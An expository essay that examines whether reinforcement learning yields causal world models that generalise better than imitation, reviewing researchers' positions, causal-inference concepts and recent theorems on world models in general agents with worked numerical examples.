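# Does reinforcement learning build causal world models that generalise better than imitation?

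## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation learning are two ways of training a computer system to act. RL trains the system to earn more reward from its own actions. For example, a chess program plays many games, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Imitation learning trains the system to reproduce what a demonstrator did or wrote, such as a grandmaster's moves or the text of an encyclopaedia. Developers use both methods to train most leading AI systems. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to continue text that people wrote, and later receives rewards for solving problems or giving answers that people rate highly.

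A common view is that reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation produce different kinds of knowledge. In its strong form, the claim is that a system trained by RL learns a causal model of its world by acting and meeting the results, and that this model lets it handle situations it has never met. Imitation, on this view, teaches a system only what somebody did in familiar situations, so the system fails in new ones.

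### Who holds the claim and who denies it

Richard Sutton, a founder of RL and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, comes closest to the strong form of the claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that LLMs only mimic "things that have a model of the world: people." For Sutton, a world model predicts what will happen, whereas an LLM predicts what a person would say. He also argued that an agent can predict the result of its action and learn from the difference between that prediction and what happens. An LLM in conversation can't learn this way, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same whatever the user replies.

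Silver and Sutton (2025) made the wider case a few months earlier in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, where Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. In a thought experiment, they suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each stage by running experiments, which a pure imitator never does. Silver and Sutton also cite the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which proposes that the abilities that make up intelligence can emerge from maximising reward.

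Neither source goes as far as the strong claim, though. Silver and Sutton present the world model as a component that engineers might build into an agent, not as something reward produces on its own. In the interview, Sutton lists four parts of an agent: a policy (the rule that picks actions), a value function (an estimate of how well things are going), a representation of the current state, and a transition model of what each action leads to. Sutton says the transition model is "not learned from reward" but from doing things and seeing what happens, and that reward is a small but crucial part of what it predicts. Sutton is even more pessimistic about generalisation, saying that no current method, including RL, reliably makes learning in one state carry over well to another. When a system does generalise well, Sutton credits the researchers who adjusted it until it did.

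Sutton repeated part of this in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said the field does not yet have an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he partly allowed that a counterexample might exist. Javed, Sutton's co-founder and former student, narrowed the statement to models whose abstractions the agent has found for itself. So the best-known advocate of learning from experience believes neither that reward alone produces the model nor that today's RL generalises well.

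The standard argument on the other side comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, who gave it to Patel in March 2023. He argued that to predict the next word well enough, a network has to capture whatever in the world produced the statistical regularities in text, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. He also argued that imitation need not stop at the human level, because a network asked what a person of far greater insight would do might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data.

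The argument depends on what counts as predicting text "well enough". A perfect predictor would need everything that bears on the text, but actual predictors are imperfect, and we can't tell from the argument which of their successes rest on an understanding of the world and which on surface patterns. Sutskever was later more cautious, saying in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He suggested two explanations. The "more whimsical" one was that RL makes models too single-minded. The other was that companies choose RL tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100. If that is right, RL as companies now practise it makes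 a system narrower, which is nearly the opposite of the claim.

Patel took a middle position against Sutton, arguing that LLMs already contain the best world models anyone has built and that imitation gives RL a starting point, because a system that never gets an answer right never earns a reward to learn from. Patel followed up about a week later in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), calling imitation learning continuous with and complementary to RL.

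### The two training objectives

The difference between the methods is easiest to see in the quantities they maximise. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets both out in one notation. At each step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ of what it has observed and done so far, and a task *g*. Its policy π gives a probability to each possible action *a*ₜ. The environment then moves from its current state *s*ₜ to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ according to its dynamics, written p(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). RL looks for the policy that maximises the expected total reward over an episode of *T* steps:

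E[ Σₜ r_g(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ], where *a*ₜ comes from π(· | *h*ₜ, *g*) and *s*ₜ₊₁ comes from p(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, takes a fixed set of recorded histories and actions and maximises the log-probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrator did:

Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *g*), summed over the recorded examples.

Suppose demonstrators at a junction turned left 90 times out of 100, and a left turn earns a reward of 1 while a right turn earns 2. The policy that maximises the log-probability of the demonstrators' actions turns left 90% of the time, while the policy that maximises reward always turns right. If the designers had chosen the rewards badly and the demonstrators knew better, the imitation policy would drive better.

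In the RL objective, the policy also determines the data. Changing the policy changes which states come next, so the score depends on the dynamics of the environment. In behaviour cloning, the demonstrator's histories stay fixed whatever the policy does. Neither objective has a term for predicting *s*ₜ₊₁. If a robot's policy network trained only on one of these objectives contains a model of the world, the model is there because it helped to earn reward or to match the demonstrator.

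Text complicates this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to an LLM after its main training, called pre-training. People or another model write good answers, and SFT raises the log-probability of those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pre-training applies the same objective to a huge body of text. Sutton treats every next token as an action, the thing the model ought to say. But Zhu points out that text also records what happened, so the next token may be somebody's action, the consequence of an action, or the action that explains a known result. A sentence about a dropped glass that shattered gives the model indirect practice in predicting a consequence. Imitating human writing therefore covers much more than imitating a driver's actions, and some of the disagreement between Sutton and Patel stems from this difference.

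Training methods differ in where their data comes from, as well as in whether they use reward or imitation. On-policy data consists of rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, by the policy being trained. Logged or offline data comes from someone else, or from an earlier policy. RL usually uses on-policy data and imitation usually uses logs, but either can use the other kind. Offline RL learns from rewards in old logs, and an imitator can learn from a demonstrator who supplies the right action for situations the imitator has got itself into. Decision Transformer, one of Zhu's examples, falls between RL and imitation. It learns from logs by predicting the recorded action given the past and the total reward still wanted, so it adds reward information to otherwise plain supervised prediction. When a reward-trained system beats an imitator, the cause may be the reward, or it may be that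 only the reward-trained system learned from its own mistakes.

RL can be model-based or model-free. Model-based RL has a separate component that predicts the environment, and uses it to try out actions before taking them or to generate extra training data. Model-free RL learns a policy or a value function directly from experience, without such a component. The strong claim is mainly interesting for model-free RL, because in model-based RL the engineers build in a model themselves.

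### State representations and world models

"World model" has several meanings, and the looser ones make the claim nearly impossible to refute. Zhu's own definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, so a network that only represents where the chess pieces are has a world model. A stricter definition calls this a state representation and reserves "world model" for information that predicts what follows from a given state and action, such as where the pieces will be after a particular move. Sutton uses the stricter definition, which is the one that matters for acting in new situations, because choosing between two untried actions requires some idea of what each would lead to.

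In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent for a simulated car race seen from above, with separate networks for its state representation and its world model. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of a random policy and used them to train both networks. The state representation, V, compresses each video frame into 32 numbers. The world model, M, was trained after V and uses those numbers and the action to predict the numbers for the next frame. A small controller with 867 parameters then learned to drive from the outputs of V and M, and only the controller had access to the reward.

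With V alone, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners, and averaged 632 points over 100 tracks, with a spread of 251. Adding M's internal state raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task, and cut the spread to 21. The comparison slightly overstates M's contribution, since a somewhat larger controller using V alone averaged 788. More important for the claim, M learned to predict the consequences of actions without receiving a reward, from data that no skilled driver had produced.

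A model can also learn to predict without recorded actions. V-JEPA, a system from Meta, learns from ordinary videos to predict how a scene will continue. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) describes it as showing something like surprise at physically impossible scenes. Such a system isn't a world model in the strict sense until it can also take an action as input, but it has learned part of what one requires without reward or a demonstrator's actions to copy.

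### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A model can predict well and still be wrong about causes. Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) calls seeing, doing and imagining. The first is association, P(Y | X = x), which is how likely Y is when X is observed to be x. The second is intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)), which is how likely Y is if someone sets X to x from outside. The third is the counterfactual, which is what Y would have been had X been different, given what did happen. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses heart failure as an example. A doctor might ask how likely heart failure is given a patient's blood pressure, how that probability would change if the patient took up regular exercise, and whether this patient would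 have avoided heart failure by starting to exercise a year earlier.

The levels are distinct because data from a lower one does not settle questions at a higher one. Schölkopf and colleagues use the old observation that European countries with more storks have more births. Some invented figures for 100 regions make the point exact:

| | Births high | Births low |
|---|---|---|
| Storks common | 41 | 9 |
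| Storks rare | 9 | 41 |

Births are high in 41 of the 50 regions where storks are common, or 82%. Three causal explanations produce this table. In the first, storks bring babies. Half the regions have many storks, and births are high in 82% of those and in 18% of the rest. In the second, babies attract storks. Half the regions have high births, and storks are common in 82% of those and in 18% of the rest. In the third, neither affects the other, but economic development affects both. Half the regions are developed, and a developed region has a 90% chance of many storks and, independently, a 90% chance of high births. In an undeveloped region, each chance is 10%. Development is a confounder, an unobserved common cause. The chance that a region has both many storks and high births is ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, as in the table.

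The stories disagree as soon as somebody acts on them:

| Causal story | Births high where storks happen to be common | Births high if a government releases storks everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Storks cause births | 82% | 82% |
| Births cause storks | 82% | 50% |
| Development causes both | 82% | 50% |

More counting would not distinguish the three explanations without extra assumptions or measurements of other variables. But releasing storks in a random half of the regions would distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

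Counterfactual questions require still more information than questions about interventions. Suppose that storks do cause births, and that an experiment has confirmed that births are high in 82% of regions given many storks and 18% of regions given few. Births could rise with storks in 82% of regions and fall with them in the other 18%. Or they could rise with storks in 64%, be high regardless in 18% and be low regardless in 18%. Every experiment that sets the number of storks and counts the births would give the same averages in both cases. Now take a region with few storks and few births, and ask whether more storks would have raised its births. The answer is certainly yes in the first case, but in the second the probability is only 64/82, or about 78%.

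An agent that tries actions works at least in part on the second level. Many RL methods estimate the total reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state. Schölkopf and colleagues note that this quantity is close to an intervention, because it concerns the return under do(action). But it covers only the reward, and an agent could know it without knowing how anything else responds. An imitator that learns from logs has only a record of the demonstrator's choices, which had causes of their own, some of them perhaps invisible to the learner. The imitator may therefore rely on something that merely accompanies the right action, a problem known as causal confusion.

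### New goals and changed worlds

"New situations" also covers several things, and a system may cope with one but not another. In Zhu's notation, the reward depends on the task and the dynamics depend on the environment, and either the task or the environment can change while the other stays the same.

If a robot that has learned to fetch a cup from a kitchen is asked for a plate, the goal is new, but the floor, the cupboard doors and the grip of its fingers haven't changed. A robot with a good world model could keep the whole model and use it to work out a new plan, while a robot with only a policy for fetching cups has nothing to plan with. If the goal stays the same but the floor is wet, the old plan may fail, and so may the old model, since it predicts the wrong result for a sharp turn. A world model helps here only if the robot can notice the error and correct it.

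In an intermediate case, the goal and the rules stay the same but the mix of circumstances shifts. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries' stations stand at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. A model that stores the distribution of altitudes, and separately the temperature to expect at each altitude, has to change only the distribution of altitudes when it is applied to the other country. A model that stores the distribution of temperatures and the altitude to expect at each temperature has to change both parts. A warming climate would instead change the temperature at each altitude and leave the stations where they are.

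Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesise from cases like this that small changes in the world usually affect only a few causal mechanisms, so a model with a separate part for each mechanism needs only a small adjustment. This is the best general reason to expect causal knowledge to help in new situations, but it is still a hypothesis. Even if it is correct, the model still has to be adjusted after a change. The theorems that link generalisation to world models also depend on whether the goal or the environment varies.

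### Four questions inside the claim

The strong claim runs together four questions, and evidence that answers one of them often leaves the others open.

1. Is there a model inside the system? Skilled behaviour does not show it, since a long enough list of situations and good responses would produce the same behaviour with no prediction in it. One has to test what the system predicts, or look inside the network. Even then, a state representation is easier to find than a world model, and is easy to mistake for one.

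2. Is the model causal? A model may predict accurately as long as somebody acts the way the demonstrator did, and go wrong once the system does something else, as the stork counts do once a government starts releasing storks. A test has to set variables from outside, and include actions that were rare in the training data.

3. Does the model help in new situations? A network may contain information that its choice of action never draws on. A system may also cope with novelty for a duller reason, namely that its training was so varied that little in the test was really new to it.

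4. Does the reward account for the result, or does the data? RL and imitation usually differ in both at once, so a plain contest between them cannot tell. A fair comparison holds the data fixed and changes the training signal, or holds the signal fixed and changes who produced the data. There is already some reason to keep the two apart: when Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained LLM agents to work at a computer's command line, reward alone raised the share of tasks they solved but barely improved their predictions of what the computer would print next.

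## What theorems say a generalising agent must know

Since 2024, several papers have tried to settle by proof whether an agent can cope with new situations without a world model. They assume that an agent does well across a wide range of goals or environments, and show that its choices then reveal how its environment works. Because these proofs assume the agent is already competent, supporting the claim about RL also requires showing that RL training produces that competence.

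### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. People still quote this claim, but it is stronger than the proof supports. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticisms that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "good" loosely, and that their proof does not clearly establish the result.

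*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap in Conant and Ashby's argument that a good regulator must be a model of its system. Under several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby showed that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. They then counted the list of states and actions as a model of the system, even though the action can be the same for every state. If a room stays steadiest with the heater always on, a heater with its switch jammed on is a good regulator and, by this definition, a model of the room.

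Representation theorems, another old family of results, have a different limitation, which is that they don't show an agent's beliefs to be true. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected payoff under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign a world model of this kind even to an agent that acts at random. They and the other recent researchers set a harder test, in which an observer who sees only the agent's policy must be able to recover the environment's real probabilities to within a stated error.

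### Agents that cope with changed worlds

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep doing well when somebody changes the environment. It describes the environment by a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret, written δ, is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

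The changes are local interventions. An intervention may fix a variable at one value, shift it by a constant, swap true for false, or hide one of the agent's observations. Interventions can also be mixed, so that each happens with a set probability. *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, describes the agent as a "policy oracle", a function that takes in an intervention and returns a policy. The agent is therefore told what has changed and doesn't have to discover it, which is a large advantage that a robot in the real world rarely has.

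If the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the payoff. If it has a small regret δ, the recovered probabilities are wrong by at most γ(δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may miss weak causal links because these errors can hide them. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret after an intervention. That regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

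The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides each morning, without looking outside, whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home earns 0. An observer knows these payoffs but not the chance of rain. The observer tells the agent that, with probability *q*, somebody will force the day to be dry, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is 80%, the umbrella's expected payoff is

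(1 − *q*)(0.8 − 0.2) − *q* = 0.6 − 1.6*q*.

An optimal agent therefore carries the umbrella when *q* is below 0.375 and leaves it at home above that. The observer can work backwards from this threshold to calculate that the chance of rain is 80%.

The same method reveals causes. Suppose the observer tells the agent that somebody has jammed the barometer at "fair". In ordinary data, a "fair" reading goes with dry days, so an agent that knew only this association would leave the umbrella at home and get wet. An agent with no regret keeps the same switching point, because the needle has no effect on the rain. If somebody clears the clouds away instead, the agent should leave the umbrella at home. An agent that responds correctly to every such change has to distinguish the causes of rain from things that merely accompany it, so an observer can identify the causes from the agent's responses.

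Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two unobserved yes-or-no variables, to measure how errors in the graph and the probabilities depend on regret. Environments this small can check the method, but they can't show that it would work on a household robot. The theorem also has exceptions, though they require exact coincidences. For example, if a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average, the best policy ignores it, so nobody can detect it from the agent's behaviour.

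A more serious restriction, which the LessWrong walk-through calls "pretty major", is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but moving a chess piece or a robot does not, so the theorem excludes the sequential tasks that RL is mostly used for. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They proved that robust agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment, and applied the result to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. Their algorithm still queries an oracle for optimal policies, so it too starts from an agent that is already robust to distribution shifts.

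### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed in their 2025 theorem and varied the goal. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. A transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A table of all the transition probabilities is a world model in the strict sense.

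The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes a goal as part of its input. A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Harder goals combine simple ones, either in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a repair step by step, with the right result each time, or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A failure rate of δ means that, on every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

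From such an agent's policy alone, an observer can estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.3, an optimal agent at depth 101 must know the probability to within 0.065. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent must know it just as accurately at depth 1,001, so even an agent that usually fails at long plans needs accurate knowledge.

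The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, the permitted error for an optimal agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and know almost nothing about an event that happens one time in a thousand. Since unusual events are often what makes a situation new, the theorem falls short of the popular claim.

Agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent that is optimal for every next-step goal gives no bounds on any single transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal at the next step. If a green button is more likely than a red one to open a door, the agent should press the green one whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. The proof uses a case where every action has the same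 effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

### Reading a probability from a series of bets

The theorem for many goals also works by finding a switching point, this time in a series of bets. Suppose a kitchen robot presses the igniter on a gas ring, and the ring lights 30% of the time. After each press, the robot turns the gas off and tries again. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left and then get at most *k* lights in *N* presses, or step right and then get more than *k*. The robot's first step shows the observer which bet it has taken.

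With 10 presses, the chances are:

| *k* | At most *k* lights | More than *k* lights | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | more than *k* |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | more than *k* |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | more than *k* |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | at most *k* |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | at most *k* |

An optimal robot switches at *k* = 3. We estimate the probability by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of presses, which gives (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. Subtracting a half puts the estimate midway between the last bet of one kind and the first of the other. With 100 presses, the chance of at most 29 lights is 46.2% and the chance of at most 30 is 54.9%, so the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 29.5/100 = 0.295. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome fills in the table.

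A less competent robot leaves more room for error in the estimate. Suppose it bets consistently, but its chance of success may be as low as half the best possible. With 10 presses it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which gives estimates from 0.15 to 0.35. With 100 presses it must switch somewhere from 28 to 32, which gives estimates from 0.275 to 0.315. The range narrows because a long series of presses makes most of the bets lopsided, and a robot that took the wrong side of a lopsided bet would fall below this low standard.

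The observer reads only the robot's first step, so nobody has to light the ring a hundred times. But the robot must understand the goal and be able to carry it out, and these goals are unusual. A goal with *N* presses has depth 2*N* + 1, because the opening step counts as one sub-goal and each press adds two more. A goal like "at most 3 lights in 10" also allows many different sequences of successes and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the depth *n* increases, roughly in proportion to log *n*/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

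Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method, in which the agent bets on a run of successes against a run of failures. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action could lead to at most 5 next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random action, ten agents for each amount, and then recovered the transition table from the agents' choices. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

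| Greatest depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals improved the recovery up to a point, after which the agent's experience limited it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovery still worked because they did well on average.

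However, the agents were model-based. Each learned a model from the random steps and planned with it, though the recovery method used only the resulting choices. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one. It does not show whether model-free RL would produce one, and the agents learned from neither reward nor demonstrations.

### Why new goals demand less than new worlds

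An agent that can pursue any goal in one environment may not know causes that an agent robust to changes in the environment must know. Richens and colleagues concluded this by combining the 2024 and 2025 theorems. For example, an environment's state might include the air pressure and the position of a barometer needle, both of which change within a single time step. The transition table gives the chance of each combination of pressure and needle position after each action. An agent with that table can plan for any goal involving either variable.

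But the numbers in the table would be the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, as with the storks and the births. Which explanation an agent uses doesn't affect its plans as long as nobody interferes with the barometer. If somebody glues the needle in place, though, the pressure will go on changing as before under the first explanation but not under the second. An agent that still has low regret after this change must have a model in which the pressure moves the needle.

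The goal-pursuing agent does have to know some causal facts, namely the effects of its own actions. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), this holds if choosing an action amounts to an intervention in Pearl's sense. The recovered table then approximates the probability of each next state given do(action), and any mismatch between choosing and intervening adds to the error.

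What varies during RL training therefore matters. A robot rewarded for fetching a thousand different objects from one kitchen has a reason to learn what its movements do in that kitchen. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot has learned which features of the kitchen cause which others, and it may need to know this to cope with a change to the kitchen.

### Random policies, average competence and hidden states

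The theorems of 2024 and 2025 require a limit on regret that holds for every intervention or every goal. Real agents do well on some tasks and badly on others. Many also sample their actions from learned probabilities, and few observe the full state of their environment. Work published in 2026 relaxes these conditions, but an observer can then recover less.

Nayebi replaced the worst-case limit with a limit on average regret over the betting goals, and allowed random policies. An observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 to *N*, subtracts a half and divides by *N*. If the agent never errs, this gives the same estimates as before, 0.25 and 0.295 for the gas ring. If the robot takes the better bet only 90% of the time, whatever the odds, the estimate is 0.336 with 100 presses and settles near 0.34, instead of 0.3, with more presses. Nayebi's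 error limit likewise contains a term that is proportional to average regret and that deeper goals do not reduce.

Cifuentes handles this robot better by noting which bet it takes more than half the time. With 100 presses, the majority choice switches at 30, exactly as the perfect robot's choice does. But he requires the agent to keep its failure rate below one half on every goal, while Nayebi requires only good performance on average.

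When the agent can't see the whole state, bets on whether an event will happen reveal less. Nayebi constructed two environments in which a hidden fact is true with different probabilities, both above one half. If the probability is 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other, the best bet is always that the fact is true, so no observer can tell from the bets which environment the agent is in. To recover the probability, the observer has to ask the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds. If the agent prefers the event when the lottery's chance of winning is 0.55 or lower, and prefers the lottery when it is 0.65 or higher, the event's probability is about 0.6. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

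Hidden states also make memory necessary. Suppose two hotel corridors look identical, but the lift is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that remembers how it arrived can go the right way in both, but one whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must go wrong in at least one. Nayebi derived a minimum regret that depends on how often the agent's memory fails to distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies memory in agents that aren't told which task or environment they are in, which is closer to the situation of a robot in an unfamiliar building. The earlier theorems supply that information as an input. Without it, any knowledge of the environment has to be in what the agent retains from its own history.

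An agent can pass all of these tests and still be unable to answer counterfactual questions. Nayebi proved this with two machines, each with a hidden coin, two buttons and a lamp. On machine I, the lamp lights on heads whichever button is pressed. On machine II, the first button lights the lamp on heads and the second lights it on tails. Either button lights the lamp half of the time on both machines, so an agent can pursue every goal equally well without knowing which machine it has. If an agent presses the first button and the lamp lights, the second button would also have lit it on machine I, but not on machine II. Even perfect competence at the betting goals would not show which is true. In an environment without chance, however, knowing the result of every action is enough to answer counterfactual questions.

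### One reward instead of many goals

These theorems cover goal-conditioned agents, but most agents in RL experiments train on a single reward. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. They assume that the agent sees the full state, that its policy is deterministic, and that the observer initially considers all possible transition tables equally likely. The information equals the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. This result holds for every reward that distinguishes at least two states, whether rewards are totalled over a fixed period, discounted over time or averaged.

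The proof relies on a symmetry between policies. If one policy is best in an environment, swapping the effects of the actions wherever it differs from another policy produces an environment in which the other policy is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments by a factor of 5²⁰, which is about 46 bits of information. That is less than the 64 bits computers commonly use to store a single number, and a full transition table for an environment of that size contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

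Writing down one action for each of the 20 states also takes exactly 46 bits. So the "implicit world model" that optimality guarantees here is no larger than a list of correct actions, which need not contain any predictions. An RL agent's network may hold more than its policy reveals, such as estimates of future reward, but this theorem doesn't require it to. This is consistent with the result for immediate goals. A policy can reveal which actions are better, and so carry information about the environment, without revealing how probable anything is.

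Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the 2025 theorem are unnatural. In their view, succeeding at those goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The objection has some force, because a robot that bets correctly on how many times a light will come on in a hundred presses has in effect answered a question about probability. It's then less surprising that such answers can be combined into a model. Richens and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that their proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. It is still unknown which everyday tasks would be enough.

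### What follows for reinforcement learning

None of the theorems depends on how the agent learned. Richens and colleagues state that theirs holds whatever the training and architecture, and Richens and Everitt illustrate the 2024 theorem with an ordinary supervised classifier. If behaviour cloning perfectly reproduced the policy of a competent, goal-conditioned expert, an observer could extract the same world model from the clone as from the expert. An observer could also extract a world model from an LLM trained only to imitate text, if it could pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The theorems therefore contradict the claim that imitation can't, in principle, produce a world model.

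The theorems also do not show that RL produces the required competence. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to keep its regret low across many different training tasks may be pushed to learn how its environment works, and can then use that knowledge on tasks outside its training. This is plausible, but the pressure comes from the variety of the tasks. An imitator whose demonstrations cover the same variety would be under similar pressure, while an RL agent with one reward in one environment would be under much less. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. To establish an advantage for RL, experiments would have to show that reward leads agents to competence on many goals where imitation does not.

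The popular claim also reverses the order of the proof by starting with a model and concluding that the agent will generalise. The converse in Richens and Everitt (2024) supports this only in part. It shows that someone with a good causal model could work out a good policy, but the agent still has to do so, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment well and fail through planning errors. When an RL agent fails in an unfamiliar setting, the theorems don't show whether it lacked the model or couldn't use it.

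Richens and colleagues sum up their result as "No model-free path to general agents". They are arguing against the view, associated with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that an intelligent agent can respond to the world directly without representing it. Model-free training could still produce a general agent, but their theorem shows that the agent's policy would then contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

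A policy can contain that information without the agent using it. In the gas ring example, the observer lines up the bets, finds the switching point and calculates 0.295, and the robot may never represent that number. An enormous table listing a good first step for every goal would pass the same test. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, saying they have proved that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the 2024 theorem also leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. It adds that the extraction needs unlimited, exact queries to the policy, and lists recovering world models from behaviour among its open problems. To find out whether an agent consults a model when it acts, researchers have to examine the network itself, as some have done with an agent trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

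## What each training signal can reveal in principle

The theorems about general agents assume the agent is already competent, so they don't support one training method over the other. The best theoretical case for RL is that an RL agent can run experiments during training by choosing its own actions, while an imitator has only a record of somebody else's choices.

### Acting and watching

Suppose a porter at a small railway station raises a flag for half of the trains, and exactly those trains stop. The flag may stop them, or the porter may have a timetable showing which trains will stop and raise the flag to alert the passengers. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, uses a case with this structure to prove that two worlds can produce identical recordings and still respond differently to an action. No number of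 recordings would show whether the flag stops the trains. But a learner without a timetable could raise the flag for the next ten trains. If the flag has no effect, the chance that all ten stop is only 1 in 1,024.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that conditional probabilities are already causal when an agent learns from its own interaction. Such an agent bases its choices only on what it has observed, so no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the result. How often trains stop after the agent raises the flag is therefore the probability that they stop given do(flag).

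Recordings also omit the results of actions that the demonstrator never takes. In another of Yu's examples, the demonstrator always picks an option worth ½. The other option is worth 1 in one of two possible environments and 0 in the other. A learner that picks the untried option with probability *p* has a regret of (1 − *p*)/2 in the first environment and *p*/2 in the second. Setting *p* = ½ minimises the worst-case regret, at ¼. Behaviour cloning never picks the untried option, so its regret is ½ if that option is the better one. Trying the option once identifies the environment, so a learner that does this has no regret afterwards.

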